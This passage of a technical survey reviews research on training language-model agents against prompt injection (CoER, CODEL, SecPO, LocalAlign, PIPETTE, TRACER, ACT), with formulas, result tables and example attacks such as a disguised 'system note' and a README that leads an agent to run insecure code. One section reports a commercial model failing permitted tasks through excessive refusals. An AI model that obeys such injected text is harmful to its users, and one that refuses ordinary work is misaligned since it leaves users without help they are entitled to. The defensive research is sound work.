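|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
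| Joint training, no saved opponents | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training with saved opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Full CoER | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

After joint training alone, a quarter of the adaptive attacks still succeeded, only about five percentage points fewer than after training on templates with a similar algorithm. Most of the improvement came from the third stage, where the agent copied stronger models and so could learn which actions to take, not just whether a whole run had gone well. Joint training still helped with this stage. When Zhang and colleagues kept the teachers and the amount of data the same, the agent did best if it had first gone through joint training and then learned from demonstrations collected during attacks by the saved attackers.

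Training made the agent more robust without making it less useful. Without attacks, it completed 80.5% of tasks, compared with 77.9% before training. However, every defender in the table faced the same attacker, whose weights were fixed. An attacker trained against the finished agent might succeed far more often than 0.2% of the time.

### CODEL

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) also let the attacks and the defender evolve together, but they do not train the attacker's weights. Their attacker is a search program that uses a language model, GLM-5.2, to write injections, and they designed it to find attacks that take effect late.

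The researchers first rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks so that the malicious step looked like a natural part of the task and came several tool calls after the injection. They kept the attacker's goal, the injection point and the target tool the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a monitor that checks an agent's actions. This is more evidence that defences trained on blunt commands learn to rely on that bluntness to detect attacks.

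CODEL measures this delay and rewards it. If the agent reads the injection in round t_inj and first departs from the user's task in round t_dev, the latency is t_dev − t_inj, which Yang and colleagues rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The search organises possible attacks as a tree. It first chooses when to inject, then a method and then the exact wording. At each branching point it picks the option v with the highest value of

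(successes at v / visits to v) × average latency at v + C · √( ln N / visits to v )

where N is the number of visits to the branching point and C is a constant. The first part favours attacks that work and work late, and the second favours options the search has rarely tried. Suppose C is 0.5 and the search has reached a point 40 times. One method succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts with an average latency of 0.1, and another in 5 of 10 with a latency of 0.5. Their scores are 0.26 and 0.55, so the search tries the second method next, although it succeeds less often.

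After each round of search, the defender trains on the attacks that succeeded. At every step, it receives a reward of 2.0 for recognising and refusing the attack, or a penalty of 8.0 if the attack succeeds. A separate term adds 1.2 if the step advances the user's task and subtracts 2.5 if the step is wasted. Refusing the attack and continuing the task therefore gives 3.2, while refusing and abandoning the task gives −0.5. A quarter of the training prompts contain no attack, which also discourages over-refusal.

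The search shifts to other methods as the defender improves, because methods that stop working lose their high scores. This shift may be slow, since the search keeps its old counts from round to round. A method that succeeded 20 times out of 20 against an early defender still has a recorded success rate of 50% after 20 consecutive failures. However, training can't erase old methods from a search program, because it has no weights, and the second part of the formula keeps it from settling permanently on one method.

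Yang and colleagues report that CODEL cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% across three benchmarks and two base models. Agents defended with CODEL completed 83.1% of tasks under attack and 77.9% without attacks. The best of nine other defences reached 60.2% under attack. Agents would normally do worse under attack, so CODEL's two completion rates may not cover the same tasks. CODEL's result is also hard to compare with CoER's because the attacks differ.

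## Stronger training attacks and better objectives in open research

Few researchers outside the large companies can afford a training run like GPT-Red's, so others have looked for cheaper ways to find strong training attacks, or for objectives that let the model learn more from each attack. Chen and colleagues do both in SecPO, published in October 2026. They start from Meta-SecAlign's training data, search for a stronger injection for every example, and replace the DPO loss.

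### Searching against the current checkpoint

Each SecPO training example begins as it does in Meta-SecAlign, with an instruction from one sample hidden in the data of another. A search based on PAIR, the rewriting attack first used for jailbreaks, then looks for a more effective wording:

1. Eight searches start side by side, each from a different template. Some templates claim authority, for example, and others claim urgency.
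2. The current checkpoint of the model in training responds to all eight injected inputs.
3. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection, and suggests improvements.
4. An attacker model reads the recent attempts and the judge's comments, and writes eight new candidates.
5. After 30 rounds, or 240 candidates, the one with the highest score goes into training, whether or not it fully succeeded.

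In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers. The search produced a "system note" that requires an anagram of "fire" as a final validation step. The preferred response is the program alone, and the rejected response is the anagram, "rife". Unlike the templates in StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, this injection is disguised as part of the user's task.

As in IH-Challenge, SecPO uses a language model in place of PGD's gradient steps. SecPO goes through its 19,157 examples only once, in batches of 256, so training updates the model about 75 times. PGD training on images, by contrast, goes through every image many times.

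Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. The search runs quickly because it processes all the examples in a batch at once. The 288 GPU-hours don't include computation for the attacker and the judge, which are Gemini models that Chen and colleagues accessed through Google's paid service.

Chen and colleagues considered two other kinds of attack for the search and rejected both. One kind, gradient-guided attacks, seemed too slow to them because even the fastest need about one GPU-minute per example. That comes to about 320 GPU-hours for the whole dataset, not much more than the entire SecPO run, so compute time alone is a weak reason to reject them. Chen and colleagues also argue that these attacks produce unreadable text, which a filter can easily catch, and that attackers on a commercial product don't have the model's weights.

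The other option was to train an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the defender, which they call almost infeasible outside the leading companies. That overstates the difficulty, since CoER did it for a nine-billion-parameter agent, although most of the agent's robustness came from a later stage.

They did try training against embedding attacks, which had worked against jailbreaks for Xhonneux and colleagues. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into or near each injection and optimised them for five or ten steps. Static SEP injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time against the six resulting models, compared with 1.8% for ordinary Meta-SecAlign training. One of the six also lost almost half of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The experiment was small and didn't include adaptive attacks, but it suggests that training against embedding attacks may not help with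 prompt injection as it did with jailbreaks.

### A reference model that obeys injections

The second change concerns the reference model in the DPO loss. Under certain assumptions, minimising that loss is equivalent to maximising

E[ r(x_inj, y) − β · KL( π_θ(· | x_inj) ‖ π_ref(· | x_inj) ) ]

Here x_inj is the input with the injection, and r is a reward for secure responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the response probabilities of the model being trained and those of the reference model, so the second term penalises differences between the two. In ordinary chat training, this keeps the model from producing nonsense, but in training against prompt injection, it pulls the model back towards a reference model that obeys the injected instruction.

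Chen and colleagues replace this reference with their ideal model, whose response probabilities developers can compute by giving the undefended model the clean input, x_clean. The policy that maximises the new objective is

π*(y | x_inj) = π_ref(y | x_clean) · exp( r(x_inj, y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x_inj, y) = β log[ π*(y | x_inj) / π_ref(y | x_clean) ] + β log Z

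The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the rejected response's reward is subtracted from the preferred one's. DPO assumes that the preferred response wins a comparison with probability σ(difference in reward). Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the SecPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean) ] )

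The loss differs from DPO only in the reference model's input. Its derivation assumes that the training pairs behave like noisy comparisons, but SecPO's pairs have fixed labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that this assumption holds, so the case for the loss depends on the experiments.

CAPO, an earlier jailbreak defence by Xhonneux and colleagues, also gave its reference model the clean prompt, because training was otherwise unstable. SecPO provides a theoretical reason to do the same for prompt injection.

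### The same example under both losses

In the earlier DPO example, an email contained a question about dinosaurs, and training made the summary more likely and the dinosaur answer less likely. SecPO also needs the reference model's log-probabilities for both responses given the clean email, which doesn't contain the question. Suppose these are −35 for the summary and −90 for the dinosaur answer, which is much less likely because nobody has asked about dinosaurs.

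| Response | Reference model, injected email | Reference model, clean email | Trained model, injected email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (summary) | −80 | −35 | −40 |
| Rejected (dinosaur answer) | −30 | −90 | −60 |

With β = 0.1, the DPO margin was 7.0. The SecPO margin is

0.1 × [ (−40 + 35) − (−60 + 90) ] = −3.5

The size of the update from an example depends on σ(−margin), which here is 0.0009 for DPO and 0.97 for SecPO. DPO compares the trained model with one that obeyed the injection. The trained model is already much better than that, so it learns almost nothing more from this example. It still falls far short of the model SecPO uses for comparison, which was never shown the injection.

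Because the reference model is frozen, both losses update the model's parameters in the same direction on any one example, and SecPO changes only how much each example counts. The two margins differ by β times the amount by which the injection shifted the undefended model's preference, here 0.1 × 105 = 10.5. If an injection has no effect on the undefended model, both losses give the example the same weight. SecPO therefore gives more weight to the injections that fooled the undefended model, which a higher learning rate would not do.

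In a run with static injections, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's response to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

SecPO's loss resembles that of TRADES, though Chen and colleagues do not mention TRADES. Both compare a model's output under attack with an output on the clean input, so neither uses the undefended model's behaviour under attack as a standard. In TRADES, the clean output comes from the network being trained, which can satisfy the comparison by giving every picture the same answer. SecPO prevents this by taking the clean output from a frozen copy of the model.

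### What the search and the loss each contribute

Chen and colleagues tested the models on 1,024 SEP cases with three attacks they had not used in training. Two of these, TAP and the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues, use language models to search for attacks, with up to 800 attempts per case. They trained the third, PISmith, separately against each model and allowed it ten attempts per case.

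| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | With searched injections | With searched injections and SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

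Both changes helped against every attack. The table has no model trained with the SecPO loss on static injections, so it does not show how well the loss works without the search. In a separate test that included such a model, GCG succeeded against it 15.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% against the model trained on searched injections.

The success rates are probably accurate. SEP normally counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the output, which can produce false positives, such as when "cat" appears inside "indicate". Chen and colleagues also required three language models to agree, in three votes each, that the model had followed the injection. When they checked 1,024 outputs by hand, they found no errors with this combined test and 67 false positives with the word test alone.

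The gains cost little utility. Llama's average score on six benchmarks was 46.9% without any defence and 47.5% after SecPO training.

### Reusing the attacks on another model

Chen and colleagues ran the search only against Llama. To train the open model Qwen3.6-27B, they reused the injections saved from that search. The training took seven hours on eight GPUs. Like StruQ's attacks, these injections were fixed in advance, but they were much stronger, and the trained Qwen model was about as robust as Llama.

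With the DPO loss, the genetic search succeeded 60.9% of the time against Qwen, which was trained on reused injections. That was twice its success rate against Llama, which was trained on fresh ones. The two rates were within one percentage point of each other with the SecPO loss. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that a good loss can make up for training on attacks that do not adapt to the model.

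The saved injections also helped a different training method, SecOPD, which teaches a reasoning model to imitate a teacher that sees the clean input. When Chen and colleagues replaced SecOPD's own injections with the saved ones and kept everything else the same, the genetic search's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. Anyone can now train on these injections without running the search, although attackers can study them too.

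### Agent tasks

SecPO's training data contains no tool calls, but the robustness carried over to agents. Chen and colleagues used 1,838 of the strong, fixed injections in DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search succeeds | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
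| DTaP attacks succeed | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP attacks close to the user's task succeed | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |
| Adaptive injections in images succeed (three goals) | 80–100% | 77–100% | 0% |

The 8.8% is 7 cases out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%. In the same test, the search succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 9 out of 80 cases (11.3%), a difference too small to show which model is more resistant. The AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request after each tool output, so those results don't reflect SecPO alone.

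The result for images is surprising because the training used only text. In that test, the attacker wrote instructions on a picture and had 1,600 attempts to improve them.

Chen and colleagues found that the attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's. In one DTaP case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. According to a README file, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a helper program that used MD5, an insecure hash function. The agent did both. It also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

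The average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo also rose, from $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 against SecPO, although the second figure comes from only seven successes. That would do little to deter someone who hopes to trigger a bank transfer. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could hinder attackers by having their best models refuse to write injections, as recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models do. But they found that several other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, still help.

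### Limits and over-refusal

SecPO assumes that the application marks untrusted text for the model. It trains the model to respond as though the injected text were absent, which can be wrong when a user wants an instruction in a document translated or followed. It may also fail against false information, such as an invented bug report that could lead an agent to install a malicious package without giving it an instruction. All the experiments that use the SecPO loss switch off reasoning. The main tests assume that attackers lack the weights, but Chen and colleagues have published them.

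They deny that prompt injection is solved, partly because they suspect that some commercial models gain security by refusing too much. Their evidence comes from AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan based on what it reads. For example, a user asks the agent to check the rating of some shoes and buy another pair if the rating is below 4.0. An agent that distrusts all of the shop's data cannot complete this task.

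| Model | AgentDyn tasks completed | DTaP tasks completed under attack | DTaP attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 71.7% | 65.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 71.7% | 74.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 71.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 58.2% | 2.2% |

Opus 5 completed 42 AgentDyn tasks (70.0%), one fewer than the much smaller, undefended Qwen model (71.7%). Chen and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the eight-task gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 is more informative. When they inspected Opus 5's failures, they found that excessive refusals caused many of them.

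The DTaP results come from far more cases. Opus 5 resisted attacks best but completed the fewest tasks, which is consistent with over-refusal. However, the models did not all run in the same agent software, and Opus 5 completed 93.8% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack, the same as GPT-5.5. It therefore seems to refuse too much in some settings but not others.

### Whether SecPO was the first to succeed

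Chen and colleagues state, incorrectly if taken literally, that nobody in the literature had reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection. Google DeepMind had reported in 2025 that training Gemini 2.5 on attacks found by search helped. OpenAI had reported that training on fresh attacks in IH-Challenge made GPT-5 Mini harder for people to hijack, and had published the GPT-Red paper in July 2026.

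Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim in their discussion of related work. They describe the companies' methods as proprietary, which is partly fair, since outsiders can read how GPT-Red works but cannot use it. They also set aside LocalAlign, an open defence by Gong and colleagues, because its training attacks are not strong adaptive ones. That distinction is reasonable, since LocalAlign does not search for a better wording of each injection. CoER is a closer rival, but it appeared only about a month earlier, and Chen and colleagues call it concurrent work.

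SecPO's contribution is therefore a recipe that others can repeat, with public code, training attacks and models, and results that held up against several adaptive attacks. Judging by the work the paper cites, nobody else had offered that combination for a model trained on attacks against its current checkpoint.

### Injections close to the right answer

LocalAlign makes the attacker's goal harder to tell apart from the user's instead of searching for wording, which Gong and colleagues considered would take too much computation. Suppose the user asks for a "True" or "False" answer on whether a forecast is for sunny weather, and the correct answer is "True". A Meta-SecAlign-style training injection might be a request to multiply two numbers, with the answer "98". The model can learn to reject "98" simply because it doesn't fit the user's question. A LocalAlign injection would be a question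 about whether the forecast suggests rain, with the answer "False", which fits the user's question but is the wrong answer to it.

A language model writes each of these injections in one step, after being prompted for a response close to the correct one but different from it. Because the injections vary in quality, the loss gives more weight to the examples whose wrong response is closest to the correct one. The model being defended first goes through ordinary Meta-SecAlign training so that it already has some preference for the correct response.

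Gong and colleagues tested LocalAlign on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. On Qasper, a collection of questions about scientific papers, handmade attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% against LocalAlign. The rates rose to 56.0% and 9.0% when the researchers adapted the attacks to the defence. LocalAlign also improved resistance to GCG, although its training did not optimise the wording of attacks.

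These tests did not include the language-model searches or trained attackers that succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 80% of the time, so LocalAlign may be weaker than its results suggest. SecPO's results on DTaP still support the idea behind LocalAlign, since attacks close to the user's task succeeded more often than others even after SecPO training.

### Variety in the training attacks

A search can also produce thousands of attacks that all use the same trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with the trained attackers RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked two small models on 560 agent tasks, and every successful injection went into a training set. PISmith succeeded on more tasks than RL-Hammer and collected more injections (7,132 versus 4,282 on Qwen3-4B, and 1,783 versus 1,671 on Llama 3.1 8B).

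They then trained each model on each collection and tested it on 40 AgentDojo cases with three new attacks. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
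| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two cases. On Llama, the collections were also nearly the same size. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the first row, where the difference is eight cases. This shows that a larger collection does not always give a better defence, but it is not enough to show that larger collections usually give weaker ones.

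He et al. suspect that PISmith repeated a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers have rules to encourage variety, but these are based on differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick.

PIPETTE measures variety in the method of attack instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The program turns these descriptions into vectors and finds a small dictionary of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. A language model then grades how well the dictionary explains a new injection, which gives a score E between 0 and 1. The attacker's extra reward is

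r_cov = s · (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. A successful attack that the dictionary explains well (E = 0.9) earns only 0.1 extra, while a successful attack with a new strategy (E = 0.2) earns 0.8. The dictionary keeps its old entries as it grows, so the attacker gains little by going back to an earlier trick.

He and colleagues tested coverage by measuring how well each attacker's strategies explained attacks it had never seen. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. The comparison may favour PIPETTE because it trains on a closely related score. Help Net Security also reports that nobody has checked the grader against human judgement.

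According to Help Net Security, adaptive attackers succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 cases against three models that had completed PIPETTE's full training. The cases were a demanding test because simple attacks had already worked on all of them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. But the attackers ran on a model with only four billion parameters.

### Checking each action against the user's task

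PIPETTE also trains the agent to reason, before it acts, about whether the action serves the user's task. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which describes a method called RETA. Most defences check whether text looks like an injection, but the attacker controls that text and can keep rewriting it. The user's request stays the same whatever the attacker writes, so it is a more reliable standard.

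In one of the examples, the planted text contains no command. It reads like a colleague's report that Alice has been the most active member of a Slack channel and that a certain link would be a good way to celebrate her work. A model that has learned to ignore imperative sentences may still send Alice the link, but checking whether the user wanted anything sent to her would give it a reason not to.

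RETA uses reinforcement learning to reward the agent for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and writing out this check. Each of six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% for the two models tested.

PIPETTE is probably a later version of RETA, so their results should not count as independent confirmation. The same four researchers wrote both papers. Both methods attack a frozen model, use a growing dictionary of strategies to reward variety, and then train the agent to check its actions. PIPETTE adds feedback on individual tokens, so that an agent that ignores the attack but gives up on the task can learn which step went wrong.

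The feedback matters because ordinary adversarial training made the agents much less useful in He and colleagues' first experiment. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of AgentDojo tasks before training but only about 16% after supervised fine-tuning on either collection, so its attack success rates were low partly because it did little. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of tasks before PIPETTE's training and 65.0% after, according to Help Net Security.

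An agent that checks its steps against the user's task will still approve a harmful one if it believes an attacker's claim that the step is necessary for that task. The attacks that still worked against SecPO often made this claim. The agent also has to reason with the attacker's text in its context, and GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attacks showed that a model can mistake planted text for its own reasoning.

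### The same attack through different channels

An agent may read the same sentence in a web page, a tool's output or a message from another agent. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested whether resistance to attacks in one channel carries over to the others. A small model solved a school mathematics problem, read an attack, and answered again. The attack succeeded if the first answer was right and the second was wrong. Some attacks gave instructions, while others offered a false solution or a supposedly verified answer, so the test covers misinformation as well as prompt injection.

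Mishra and colleagues tested six versions of a model they had trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time as follow-up messages and 53% of the time when the same text appeared as a retrieved document. They suggest that documents seem more authoritative, but the text's formatting and position also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

The TRACER method treats the channel as part of the attack and can sample a different channel for each training example. It rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when the new evidence is invalid and for changing a wrong answer when the evidence is valid. Another loss term keeps the model's reasoning close to what it wrote before the attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a three-billion-parameter model.

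| Training | Retrieved documents | Tool outputs | Messages from other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents only | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Tool outputs only | 15.0–20.2% | 15.0% | 15.0–20.2% |

Before training, attacks in retrieved documents succeeded 65.5% of the time. Training on documents gave the best protection for documents, while training on tool outputs protected all the channels about equally. A model trained on both had the lowest average attack success rate across the channels, at 13.9%, and attacks in documents succeeded against it 5.2% of the time.

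The reward also mattered. With document training and a reward for the right answer alone, attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time. The fuller reward reduced this to 13.8%, and the term for the model's reasoning reduced it to 6.1%. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% against the untrained model, so most of the protection held against an informed attacker.

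These results come from mathematics problems and template attacks, but production models show a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5, which was trained with an email tool, was easier to attack with TAP through the calendar. SecPO, however, transferred well to tools that were not used in training. One possible reason is that it puts all untrusted text in the same type of message, whatever its source, so the model has only one boundary to learn.

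### Matching internal activations

Training on responses becomes harder when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the training has to cover hundreds or thousands of extra tokens. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, avoid this by training on the model's state just before it begins to respond. Their method, ACT, adapts a jailbreak defence by Irpan and colleagues. It minimises

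Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h_θ(x_inj)[ℓ, t] − h_ref(x_clean)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h is the hidden activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The sum covers every layer, but only the last few tokens that both inputs share, usually about six. These are the markers that end the user's message and open the model's turn. If the activations at these tokens match those for the clean input, the model should respond as though the injection were absent. Like SecPO, ACT takes its target from a frozen model run on the clean input, but it compares activations instead of response probabilities.

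ACT involves no search. Shah and colleagues used it to train on 500 template injections and 500 harmless prompts. For comparison, they also used the same data to train the model to reproduce its full response to the clean input. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model.

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which defence did better depended on the test. Static attacks from one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time against ACT and 4.4% against response training. The adaptive attacker succeeded 37.0% of the time against ACT and 57.4% against response training, so a developer who relied on the static test would have chosen the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

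ACT did better under adaptive attack on four of the five models. On the fifth, Phi-4-reasoning, response training made the model more robust than ACT did, but the model lost much of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Neither method was robust on Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small Google model. All these tests used single prompts without tools, and the adaptive attacker had only one goal, to make the model follow the "Hacked" instruction from the StruQ and SecAlign tests.
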